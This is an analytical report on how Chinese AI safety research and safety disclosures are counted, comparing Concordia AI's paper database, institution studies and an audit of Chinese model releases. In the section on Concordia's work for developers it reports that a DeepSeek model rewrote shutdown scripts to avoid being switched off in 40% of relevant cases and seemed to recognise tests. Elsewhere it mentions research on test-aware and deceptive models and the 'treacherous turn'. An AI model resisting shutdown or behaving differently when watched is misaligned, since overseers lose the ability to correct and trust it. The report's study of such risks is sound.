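Earlier Chinese evaluations had mostly tested for toxic language, bias and forbidden content. Concordia now found some that tested for more severe risks. One was Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, which has more than 200 questions on topics including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

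Interpretability was the weak area in Concordia's database. Concordia attributed this partly to its own rule on model size, since much interpretability research uses models too small to qualify. The rule can therefore exclude useful safety research, such as studies of small models that aim to explain how such systems work in general. It probably doesn't account for the whole shortage, because Toner and Acharya, whose citation clusters had no limit on model size, had also found China well behind the United States in interpretability.

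According to Concordia's review of 2024, interpretability papers grew that year in both number and share of the total. Some researchers were looking for the neurons, layers or attention heads (components that control which parts of a text a model draws on) that make a model behave safely. Alignment and robustness still accounted for most of the research. Seventeen papers, about 8% of the year's output, had "agent" in the title, and Concordia expected that number to rise. It thought safety research as a whole might speed up if agents, robots or AI for science made big advances.

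The best account of the topics for 2025 and 2026 is a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), in which the host, Nathan Labenz, describes a two-week trip to China and discusses some recent Chinese papers. One examines whether models behave differently in safety tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Another is a benchmark for deception. A third looks at what Labenz describes as the gap between a model's surface compliance and its internal representations. Two more, both from the same group, are about models that control robots. The first, from November 2025, showed that disturbing the models' inputs could make them fail, and the second, from April 2026, presented a training method that made them more resistant.

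Labenz chose these papers to show how closely Chinese work resembles Western work, so they provide little evidence of how common each topic is. They do suggest that the subjects Concordia considered new in 2024 had become ordinary two years later. Labenz also says that interpretability is growing, which fits the trend Concordia saw in 2024.

### How far to trust the growth

Concordia's figures for 2023 hardly changed between reports, which suggests that it did not go back and add many papers to the early months. Six papers a month from April to October 2023 makes 42, and seven a month from April to December makes 63, which leaves about ten a month for November and December. For the six months from November to average nearly 15, January to April 2024 must have averaged about 17 a month, close to the 18 that Concordia later gave for 2024 as a whole.

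Labenz's reading of the companion website doesn't fit as well. He says that in 2023 there were "literally just a couple papers a month", compared with 50 to 60 by mid-2026. It seems more likely that he was looking at the lowest months at the start of a graph than that Concordia removed some early papers when it built the website. Output was growing fast, so an average of six could easily include a month or two with only two papers. The choice of starting point greatly affects the headline growth figure. Growth from a couple of papers to 57 is more than twentyfold, but growth from the 2023 average of seven is about eightfold.

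Anyone with the earlier spreadsheet could quickly check whether Concordia's criteria or searches have changed. The 2024 database should contain about 42 papers for April to October 2023, and if neither has changed, the website should list the same papers for those months.

Early 2025 most needs such a check. In its review of 2024, Concordia described that year's output as steady and suggested that interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years since ChatGPT. Six months later, the monthly count was about twice the 2024 average. Chinese researchers may really have published that much more, especially since agents were becoming more capable. But a wider search by Concordia would also have raised the count, and readers can't distinguish between the two explanations using the published averages.

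The two latest figures also each cover a single month, which makes them less reliable than averages. If papers appear roughly at random, a source averaging 36 papers a month will often have months with 30 or 42. Researchers also tend to post preprints around major conference deadlines, so April and June aren't necessarily comparable. Labenz's figure of 50 to 60 a month suggests that April 2026 wasn't an outlier. The rise is probably real, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact 58%.

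The totals for 2023 and 2026 also don't measure quite the same thing, because the meaning of "frontier" has changed. In 2024 Concordia set the threshold at about the level of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Small open models now outperform both, so if Concordia has kept that threshold, almost any paper on a language model qualifies. If it has raised the threshold, a paper that qualified in 2023 might not qualify today.

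Some of the growth also comes from researchers who changed subject. A group that studied attacks on image classifiers in 2022 and on language models in 2025 would have entered the database without doing any more safety research than before. This may help explain why Concordia's count more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, while ETO's broader count for China grew by an average of about 36% a year from 2019 to 2024. These changes of subject matter to anyone who wants to know how many Chinese researchers study the most capable systems, but they aren't evidence that the safety field as a whole grew eightfold.

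The numbers of key groups are harder to compare than the numbers of papers. The change of rule explains the fall from 13 to 11, and the later rise to 24 may be largely due to the longer period over which papers were counted. For example, a professor who guides one frontier safety paper every six months would have two papers after 13 months, which is too few for the group to be listed, but three after 20 months, which is enough, even though the group's pace hasn't changed.

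In its review of 2024, Concordia suggested that the rise to 24 groups could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But if it applied the threshold to the whole database, its count covered a longer period than the one in May. The database had grown from about 130 papers to about 270 since then, so papers and groups both roughly doubled, as one would expect if researchers had carried on as before.

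By contrast, the 2026 edition's count of 28 groups seems low. At 36 to 57 papers a month, about 550 papers would have come out in the year to June 2026, twice as many as the whole database held in December 2024, yet the count rose by only four. Perhaps a few big laboratories wrote most of the additional papers, but it seems more likely that Concordia raised the threshold again. Because the threshold seems to have changed between editions, the counts of 13, 11, 24 and 28 shouldn't be plotted as a trend.

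### Whom Concordia counts as Chinese

The two company laboratories among Concordia's 11 key groups of May 2024 were ByteDance's US-based Responsible AI team and the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia. Concordia knew that the ByteDance team was an awkward case and left it off its chart of the groups' locations.

Concordia's wording allows for both ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. The Spring 2024 edition refers to papers with a substantial contribution from "Chinese authors", while the review of 2024 refers to papers by "Chinese institutions". ByteDance is a Chinese institution wherever its staff work. Microsoft Research Asia qualifies if "Chinese" describes the authors or the place where they do the research. Concordia seems to have included a group if the institution, the authors or the location was Chinese.

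Including both Microsoft Research Asia and the ByteDance team is reasonable for a directory of people worth knowing about, but it causes trouble in a count. A count of safety expertise in China would include Microsoft Research Asia and leave out the ByteDance team, while a count of Chinese companies investing in frontier safety would do the reverse. Hardly any question calls for both. Under the strictest standard, which counts only Chinese-owned companies whose safety researchers are in China, the Spring 2024 list had no company groups.

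Five of the 24 groups on Concordia's December 2024 list were company groups. If both of the original company groups were still listed, the other three were new, and any of those three that were Chinese-owned and working in China would have been the first such groups in Concordia's data. Company groups were still a small share of the list, even though companies build most of China's leading models.

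International papers raise a similar difficulty. The Spring 2024 edition includes among its notable Chinese papers one on the risks of language-model agents in science, by an international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In its review of 2024, Concordia also praised three papers on scientific misuse as strong examples of international collaboration. For each such paper, Concordia has to judge whether the Chinese contribution is "substantial". In a database of a few hundred papers, a few dozen such decisions could noticeably change the total.

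### Counting a field it helps to build

Concordia takes part in the field it measures. One of its three main areas of work is developing technical AI safety research in China, and it organised what it describes as the country's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment. It also has a senior advisory role on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four central government departments oversee. The Spring 2024 edition discloses that companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore have paid Concordia consulting fees. It says the fees were unrelated to the report and that Concordia takes no money from governments or political groups.

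Concordia AI's counts include some of its own activity. Its review of 2024 counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance, including its own, among the 107 at the World AI Conference, up from ten of 133 the year before. It counted 16 in 2025, when it hosted a forum again. One event doesn't alter the trend, but the totals alone don't show that the organisation counting the forums also ran one.

Concordia AI's closest tie is with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which appears on a tenth of the papers. In July 2025 the two published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets red lines that a model must not cross and early warning indicators that should trigger action sooner. These cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Concordia AI's staff then contributed to a technical report that tested 18 leading models against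 the indicators. In its newsletter, Concordia AI mentioned its part in the framework but presented the laboratory's new safety projects, including the framework, as a sign that the laboratory was acting on its director's promise to make safety keep pace with capability.

Concordia also works for developers. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested the company's model in five areas of severe risk. According to Concordia, the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. One unwelcome finding was that, without additional guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognise tests of this kind,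 so the figures should be treated with caution. Concordia still included them in the summary, which suggests that pleasing the client was not its main aim.

Concordia has also criticised Chinese developers elsewhere. In 2024, before this commission, it wrote that DeepSeek's paper on an earlier model lacked concrete safety measures. It runs a monitoring platform that scores 47 models from China and abroad for capability and safety. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz cites the platform as evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If Concordia had wanted to make Chinese safety research look as large as possible, it could have counted papers on smaller models.

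Familiarity is a more plausible source of error than a wish to flatter. Concordia's staff write papers with Shanghai AI Laboratory, invite professors to their forums and train young researchers. They are likely to hear about new papers from these people right away, but may never hear about one from a university in Chengdu or Xi'an. They would then find a larger share of the papers by groups they know, and their list of key groups would make the research look more concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai than it is. The same contacts probably help Concordia find papers that a foreign analyst would miss, so they may improve the total count even if they don't improve the ranking.

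These errors matter because the figures reach other organisations. Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees. Few people in such an audience will have another source of numbers to compare with Concordia's.

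Readers can check part of Concordia's work because it publishes its list of papers. Anyone who thinks the criteria are too generous can read the papers, remove the ones on watermarks or the ones with a single Chinese co-author, and count again. ETO's published totals cover thousands of articles, too many to recount by hand. Omissions from Concordia's list are harder to find, because the list doesn't show which papers Concordia rejected or never came across. An outsider would have to search for Chinese frontier safety papers independently and see how many are missing.

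## Studies that map organisations instead of papers

Concordia AI starts with papers and identifies the groups that wrote them. Other analysts start with institutions and ask what safety work each one does. This approach includes regulators, standards committees and diplomatic bodies, which publish few or no papers, but its results depend on which institutions the analyst thinks to check.

### The search for a Chinese safety institute

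Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. These government bodies test advanced models for dangerous abilities, among other things. Several countries followed, but China had not by October 2024, so Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest looked for the nearest Chinese equivalents. They wrote their review, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, mainly for foreign institutes that wanted to know whom in China to approach.

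They began with English-language work on Chinese AI governance: Concordia AI's publications, a series by Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, and a chapter of a book by Angela Zhang on Chinese technology regulation. They then searched in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou for two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", and for "AI safety" combined with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They ran the same searches on Chinese government websites. The Mandarin searches could find institutions that English-language analysts had overlooked, but an institution that Concordia knew well had an extra chance of being included.

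To qualify, an institution had to perform at least one of three core functions of the British and American institutes: technical research (including evaluations of models), standard-setting, and cooperation at home or abroad. If this wasn't its main activity, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of it, such as several publications. The institution also had to belong to the Chinese government or have close links to it. They considered five institutions the most promising:

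| Institution | What it is | Core functions | Suggested topic for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank within the industry ministry | All three | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | All three | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research institute | All three | International cooperation |
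| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | International cooperation |

This ranks organisations as potential partners rather than by their safety research. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen isn't in the top five, although its director, Gao Wen, has written in detail about humans losing control of AI and co-authored a survey of alignment research with 153 citations in about a year. Elmgren and Guest thought the lab's close links to the Chinese military made it a less suitable partner. They ruled out the Cyberspace Administration of China because of its central role in censorship.

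The Cyberspace Administration also has influence that a study of papers alone would miss. Companies need its review before they can offer generative AI products to the public, so it would probably make the decision if China ever kept a model off the market on safety grounds. TC260 has similar influence. Over 350 people from more than 200 organisations attended a meeting of its AI safety working group in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

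Elmgren and Guest also looked at what the institutions' safety work covered. The Beijing Academy's model-testing platform, FlagEval, has a category for "safety and values". Some of its tests check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or reveals private information, which a British or American institute would also count as safety. Others check whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. At the time, none checked whether a model could escape human control. TC260's technical guidance of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but it set no specific tests for them. A later draft of a more authoritative national standard left these risks out.

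One of their examples shows how a count based on affiliation can miss an institution's involvement. In 2021, Gao and Huang Tiejun, the Beijing Academy's dean, helped write one of the most detailed Chinese-language papers on the possibility that very capable AI could escape human control. It discusses the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until people can no longer switch it off. Huang didn't list the Beijing Academy as his affiliation, so such a count wouldn't credit the paper to the academy. Elmgren and Guest knew who he was and included the paper in their account of the academy's work.

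The review doesn't measure how much work each institution does, so one with a handful of relevant publications meets the same criterion as one with fifty. It credits both the Beijing Academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory with all three functions, but Elmgren and Guest thought the academy's most significant contribution was probably bringing Chinese and foreign experts together.

The requirement for a government link also excludes most university and company groups, for which Elmgren and Guest refer readers to Concordia. Most of Concordia's key research groups are at universities, so the review leaves out most of the places where Chinese researchers do frontier safety work. The boundary also isn't very clear because, as Elmgren and Guest note, the Communist Party has extensive control over Chinese universities, so almost any academic group has some link to the state. Elmgren and Guest included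 academics only if their connections to policymakers were unusually close. Under this rule, they included Tsinghua's policy institute but none of the university's technical groups in its own right.

### Carnegie's study of the China AI Safety and Development Association

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China wasn't among the ten initial members, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Three months later, at the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to these institutes.

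In June 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest examined the association in a study for Carnegie, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Interviews were probably the only way to learn much about an organisation with so little public information, but readers can't check them as they could a list of papers. Two of the three authors had also written the counterpart review, so agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation.

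The association has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which both come under the industry ministry

Elmgren and Guest's counterpart review predicted the members well. Four of the five institutions they ranked highest joined, if Tsinghua's membership counts for its policy institute, and TC260 did not. DigiChina noticed that two newer bodies, the municipal AI safety institutes of Beijing and Shanghai, were missing. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing institute, takes part through the Institute of Automation.

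The China Center for Information Industry Development surprised Singer and colleagues the most. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the military industry, but it has little connection to AI. They suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent the interests of industrial development among members who mostly care about safety, but their evidence doesn't show which.

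Singer and colleagues found that the association had almost no capacity of its own. It appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. In the counterpart review, Elmgren and Guest had treated an English-only website as a reason to doubt that Zeng's Chinese AI Safety Network was a real centre of activity in China. The same reasoning suggests that the association was mostly for foreigners. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions.

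Some members tested models, but the association itself didn't. An analyst who counted the association as a ninth institution alongside its eight members would therefore count the same work twice. Singer and colleagues also warned that the quality and nature of the members' tests were sometimes unclear, so even a detailed study of institutions can't show whether the testing is any good.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, had written that the association was set up with government support. Singer and colleagues found such claims credible but couldn't determine the exact relationship. They thought the association's sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency. They also thought the government's support probably came more from a wish to take part in global discussions than from deep concern about safety. One sign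 they cited was that the English name puts "safety" before "development" while the Chinese name reverses the order. The word order is slim evidence, because Chinese official language often pairs the two words. The missing budget is a better sign of how much the government wanted the association to do at home.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Singer and colleagues had named the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence at home. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported mixed results that October. Chinese companies renewed their December 2024 safety pledge at the conference, now under the association's name and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original pledge, didn't take part.

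By then an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the association had government backing, which answered part of the question the Carnegie study had left open. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, Elmgren and colleagues reported that the association still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. They saw more progress among its members, particularly Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had used the British institute's testing software to evaluate frontier risks. They nevertheless judged that China's safety field was "far less mature" than America's in both technical work and policy. They gave no figures for this comparison, since a study of institutions does not produce them.

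The association was more active in technical discussions by July 2026. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the association organised a closed-door meeting on frontier evaluations and standards during that year's World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, presented his team's safety benchmarks and its work on automating evaluations. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a maturity model, which grades how developed an organisation's safety practices are.

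The association also said it would keep advancing research on evaluating frontier AI. This aim is broader than representing China abroad, but the technical work presented came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the account mentions no staff or budget for the association itself. The members seem to be doing more, with the association giving them a shared platform, much as the Carnegie study described.

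The association may also have lost some of its special diplomatic role. In 2025 it stood out as a way for China to discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding countries including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The new organisation also works outside the UN system, and its members are governments.

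China's domestic system of AI oversight still seems incomplete. In July 2024, Communist Party leaders resolved to establish an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up swiftly. The two systems may not be the same, since a security minister could well be more concerned with espionage than with AI models escaping human control.

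Foreign readers can easily get a stronger impression of the association than the Carnegie study supports. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit, calls it "China's own AI safety institute" and cites the Carnegie study as its source on the association's leadership. A reader who takes that phrase literally will picture something like the British institute, with its own laboratory and testers. The memo doesn't mention the missing staff and budget. It also dates the founding to June 2025, when the Carnegie study came out, rather than to the launch in Paris four months earlier. Other parts of the memo give better evidence of official interest, including a speech in July 2026 in which Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

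### Surveys that credit papers to a list of organisations

Some surveys of the whole field combine the two approaches by listing organisations known for safety work and crediting papers to them. Such lists often began as a service to donors. One of the compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an early collection of papers on the safety of transformative AI, wrote that helping donors to assess safety organisations was among its higher priorities. A comment on the same page describes the collection as "biased toward safety organizations". This focus on organisations suits a donor choosing between nonprofits, but it works badly for a country where most of the researchers are university professors.

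The largest recent example is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019 and found 2,328 on AI safety. The model used only titles and abstracts, so an accepted paper from a Chinese team had the same chance of selection as any other.

Chinese work becomes hard to see in the next step, which links papers to organisations. The compilers retrieved the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers and searched each one's first page and acknowledgements for names on a curated list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. They then used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement. About 600 papers had a confirmed link, and around 1,700, nearly three-quarters, had none. The compilers estimate that they missed about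 10% of affiliations, but more than 70% of the papers would still have no link after correcting for that.

The write-up names ten organisations, programmes and funders from the list, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mila, MATS and Open Philanthropy. None of the ten is Chinese. The project publishes its code and data, so anyone can check the rest of the list for Chinese entries.

Suppose that a team at Peking University gets a paper on jailbreaks into one of these conferences, with money from China's main science foundation. The paper would be one of the 2,328, but if neither the university nor the foundation is on the list, it would be among the 1,700 unlinked papers, and the charts of who publishes safety research wouldn't show it. If one of the co-authors worked at Mila, the paper could count as Mila's, because the compilers deliberately applied a loose rule to organisations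 that aren't companies. A paper can also count for the MATS fellowship even if its authors only thank the programme in the acknowledgements.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the survey had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The compilers conclude that most of the growth is coming from researchers outside the dedicated safety field. But some of these researchers may belong to Chinese groups that have worked on safety for years, such as those on Concordia's list. The survey can't show how many, but it would be fairly easy to find out by adding Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory to the survey's list and running the search again.

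A list of organisations distorts a study more if it determines which papers are collected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Of their 1,780 safety papers, 383 came from an earlier review. They collected the other 1,397, or 78%, from 35 labs and some individual researchers. The only Chinese entry on their list of labs is for two groups at Tsinghua. The list omits Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, although ETO ranks the Academy among the world's ten leading producers of highly cited safety articles.

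Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh weren't trying to compare countries, and they acknowledge that their method may be subject to selection bias, but that bias could still affect their conclusions. They find that safety research has mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities, while ethics research has dealt with injustice and tangible harms. This fairly describes organisations on the list such as Anthropic and Redwood Research. It may not fit Chinese safety researchers as well, since the word *anquan* and the content rules for Chinese developers give them reasons to work on present harms too.

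For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the research firm Arb Research, the compilers looked at every alignment paper on arXiv. They sorted most of their 800 links by research topic, so Chinese papers can appear anywhere in the review. Only the part on companies treats China separately. It lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, but gives the whole Chinese industry one paragraph. The review says there that Chinese companies "often don't attempt to be safe" and that the academic safety scene in China is growing. To find out what that scene produces, a reader would have to go through the topics and look up the authors' affiliations.

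Surveys of companies can leave China out. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and sorted the 80 relevant ones by topic. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback and 24% were about interpretability.

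They chose the three companies as arguably the leading developers, based on their large training runs, citations and chatbot quality. They said Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google also met some of these criteria, but named no Chinese firm. The choice was easier to defend in September 2024, before DeepSeek released its R1 model, than it would be now. Guest published the counterpart review with Elmgren the following month, so the choice wasn't due to a lack of interest in China.

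Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders find topics that companies were neglecting. They found no papers from the three companies on multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and warned that progress might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. But Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, had already proposed a framework for testing groups of AI agents, based on whether the underlying models show the "dark triad" of human personality traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Elmgren and Guest cite this framework in the counterpart review. A funder who read only the survey of companies would have missed this Chinese work on one of the gaps.

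## Counts of safety results published by Chinese developers

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data, but this count doesn't show whether any of them tests the models it releases. Safety papers often study another developer's model or a small one trained for the experiment. A safety disclosure, which is a published statement or test result about a particular model, can show that someone tested that model. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs disclosures more than papers.

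### The SemiAnalysis audit

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published an audit of the models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to *Reuters* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's summary of the Reuters story on the audit, SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model. Tests of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities qualified.

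China Economic Review gives the main totals. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports when the results were published. The rows for six and 13 releases show what remains after subtracting the published figures.

| Releases | Number | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Result matched to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
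| of which: available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| of which: published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| of which: timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither of the main categories | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 releases in the last row presumably came with some statement about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a particular version. Developers can publish a lot about safety without giving such a result. In April 2025, Alibaba and a state standards institute published a report with a chapter on Alibaba's safety practices. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called it a rare look inside a major Chinese developer. The chapter describes a platform called Moyu for simulating attacks on models, software that generates attacks automatically in several languages, and filters that screen users' questions and the models' answers. These descriptions cover the company's practices across its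 models, so by themselves they would not add to SemiAnalysis's count.

SemiAnalysis's standard was fairly easy to meet, since a single toxicity score was enough. Antipov reports that of the nine disclosures available by launch, only four covered how safely the model behaved and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm, so at least two covered neither. Information about these severe risks was therefore available by launch for only three of the 857 releases.

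For the 16 releases with later results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A late result can still help someone choose between models, and the developer may have run the test before launch. But many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model if a test result is bad.

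### How much the audit's design matters

Developers usually release a model in several sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough safety report only on the largest, a strict count records one disclosure for eight releases, even though most people would say the company had tested its new model. An effect like this probably lowers SemiAnalysis's figures, because 857 releases average 95 per company in less than six years, far too many for all to be flagship models. The press accounts don't explain how SemiAnalysis treated variants.

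Variants can't be the main reason the share is low, though. If only one release in five were a distinct model, there would be about 171 distinct models. Even if each of the 31 results belonged to a different model, only 18% of these models would have a published result, and 5% would have had one by launch. The share would reach half only if the nine companies had released no more than 62 distinct models since 2021, or about seven each.

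Old releases can't be the main reason for the low overall rate of published results, even though the audit begins almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have mostly appeared since late 2024, and 93% of them have no published results. Antipov calls this the most noticeable gap, though it is slightly better than the 94.9% for all releases.

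SemiAnalysis also found, according to ПРАЙМ, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how SemiAnalysis counted model variants. Z.ai came closest to a proper test of dangerous capabilities with GLM-5.3. It also released the model in stages, which Wagner and Lindblad covered in a September 2026 brief, so at least one recent flagship got more public safety work than the typical release.

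Concordia AI published its assessment of another flagship, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, on 26 November, after the audit ended. If the number in the model's name refers to a release on 13 August, the results came out 105 days later, well over the median delay in the audit. Anyone repeating the audit would have to decide whether results that DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia published count as disclosure by the developer.

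SemiAnalysis may have missed disclosures for some of the 813 releases for which it found none. Developers may publish results in Chinese-language reports or on Chinese model-sharing websites, where an English search would miss them. The press accounts don't specify which languages SemiAnalysis searched in. But for the rate to reach even 10%, SemiAnalysis would have to have missed results for 55 releases while finding them for only 31, which would take a very poor search.

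The comparison with American companies has weaker support. ПРАЙМ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish tests of dangerous capabilities, but gives no comparable count of American releases. These three companies also had the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whereas the nine Chinese developers include smaller ones such as StepFun. A matching audit would cover nine American developers, including xAI and Meta, and count every small model and minor update since 2021. The American rate would almost certainly be higher than 3.6%, but it could be far below 100%.

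Western developers look much less open when the standard is stricter. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which looked for results on tests that developers share. Most frontier developers regularly published such results for capability, but not for safety, fairness, security or factual accuracy. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI tests that Stanford tracked, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. SemiAnalysis would have accepted a result from any test, including the developer's own, so the Stanford findings don't give the missing American rate. They do suggest that much of what American companies publish is hard to compare across companies.

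Labenz argues on The Cognitive Revolution that the American lead in safeguards would be slim without OpenAI and Anthropic. He says American companies are better on average at several things, including publishing safety evaluations. If he is right, a count of nine American developers would probably show two or three that publish results for nearly every major model and several whose records are closer to those of the Chinese companies.

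### Half of the companies, few of the models

The 2026 edition of Concordia's State of AI Safety in China gives a much more favourable figure. According to Labenz, Concordia reviewed the disclosure practices of ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, though not for every release.

This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. If five of SemiAnalysis's nine companies had published all 31 results, about six each, then 56% of the companies would have published a safety result, but 96.4% of the releases would still have none. Concordia looked for something closer to results available by launch, and the nine disclosures of that kind would be enough for each of the five companies to have published one or two.

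Half of the Chinese developers in Concordia's review have published safety evaluations, so neither the law nor commercial secrecy can rule out publication altogether. But the company figure counts a developer that has published one evaluation the same as one that publishes an evaluation with every model. For someone looking for a particular Chinese model's test results, SemiAnalysis's figure gives a better idea of the chance of finding them.

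Neither figure accounts for how many people use each model. If a company published results for its most popular chatbot but none of its 94 other models, its disclosure rate would be about 1%, even though the results might cover most of its users. A count weighted by use would be more informative than either figure, but it would need usage data that companies rarely publish, and developers can't easily track who uses a downloaded model.

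On his trip, Labenz got the impression that big established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group are more inclined to do safety work than the start-ups. They have existing businesses to protect and more to lose from angering the government. This doesn't quite match the audit, in which the closest thing to a test of dangerous capabilities was for a model from Z.ai, one of the younger companies. But Labenz was talking about how much companies care about safety, and a large company could easily test a lot and publish little.

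He compares the start-ups to Meta in the years when it released its Llama models. In his reconstruction, Meta reasoned that it was about a year behind the leaders, so people had already had a year to misuse models of similar ability, and anything terrible would probably have happened by then. A start-up that reasons like this will see little point in an expensive test for bioweapons risk. The argument has some force for a company that really is a year behind, but it gets weaker as the gap closes. It also overlooks how companies release their models. OpenAI can cut off a user or add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, but the developer of a downloadable model can do neither once someone else is running it.

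Chinese regulation gives developers little reason to publish safety results. It mostly applies to the services that companies offer to the public, and a published test of the model alone wouldn't measure how the whole service behaves. Labenz, for example, noticed that some Chinese chatbots began to answer a sensitive question and then deleted the answer, presumably because a separate program was checking the output. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan said that the country's frontier AI rules don't require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. The rules mostly depend on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government", so a developer could fully comply without publishing any results.

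The latest official guidance does little to change this. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentions models that deceive their testers, escape a closed test environment or improve themselves. But Antipov notes that the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, and that frontier developers still don't have to test for dangerous capabilities.

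### Grades that depend on disclosure

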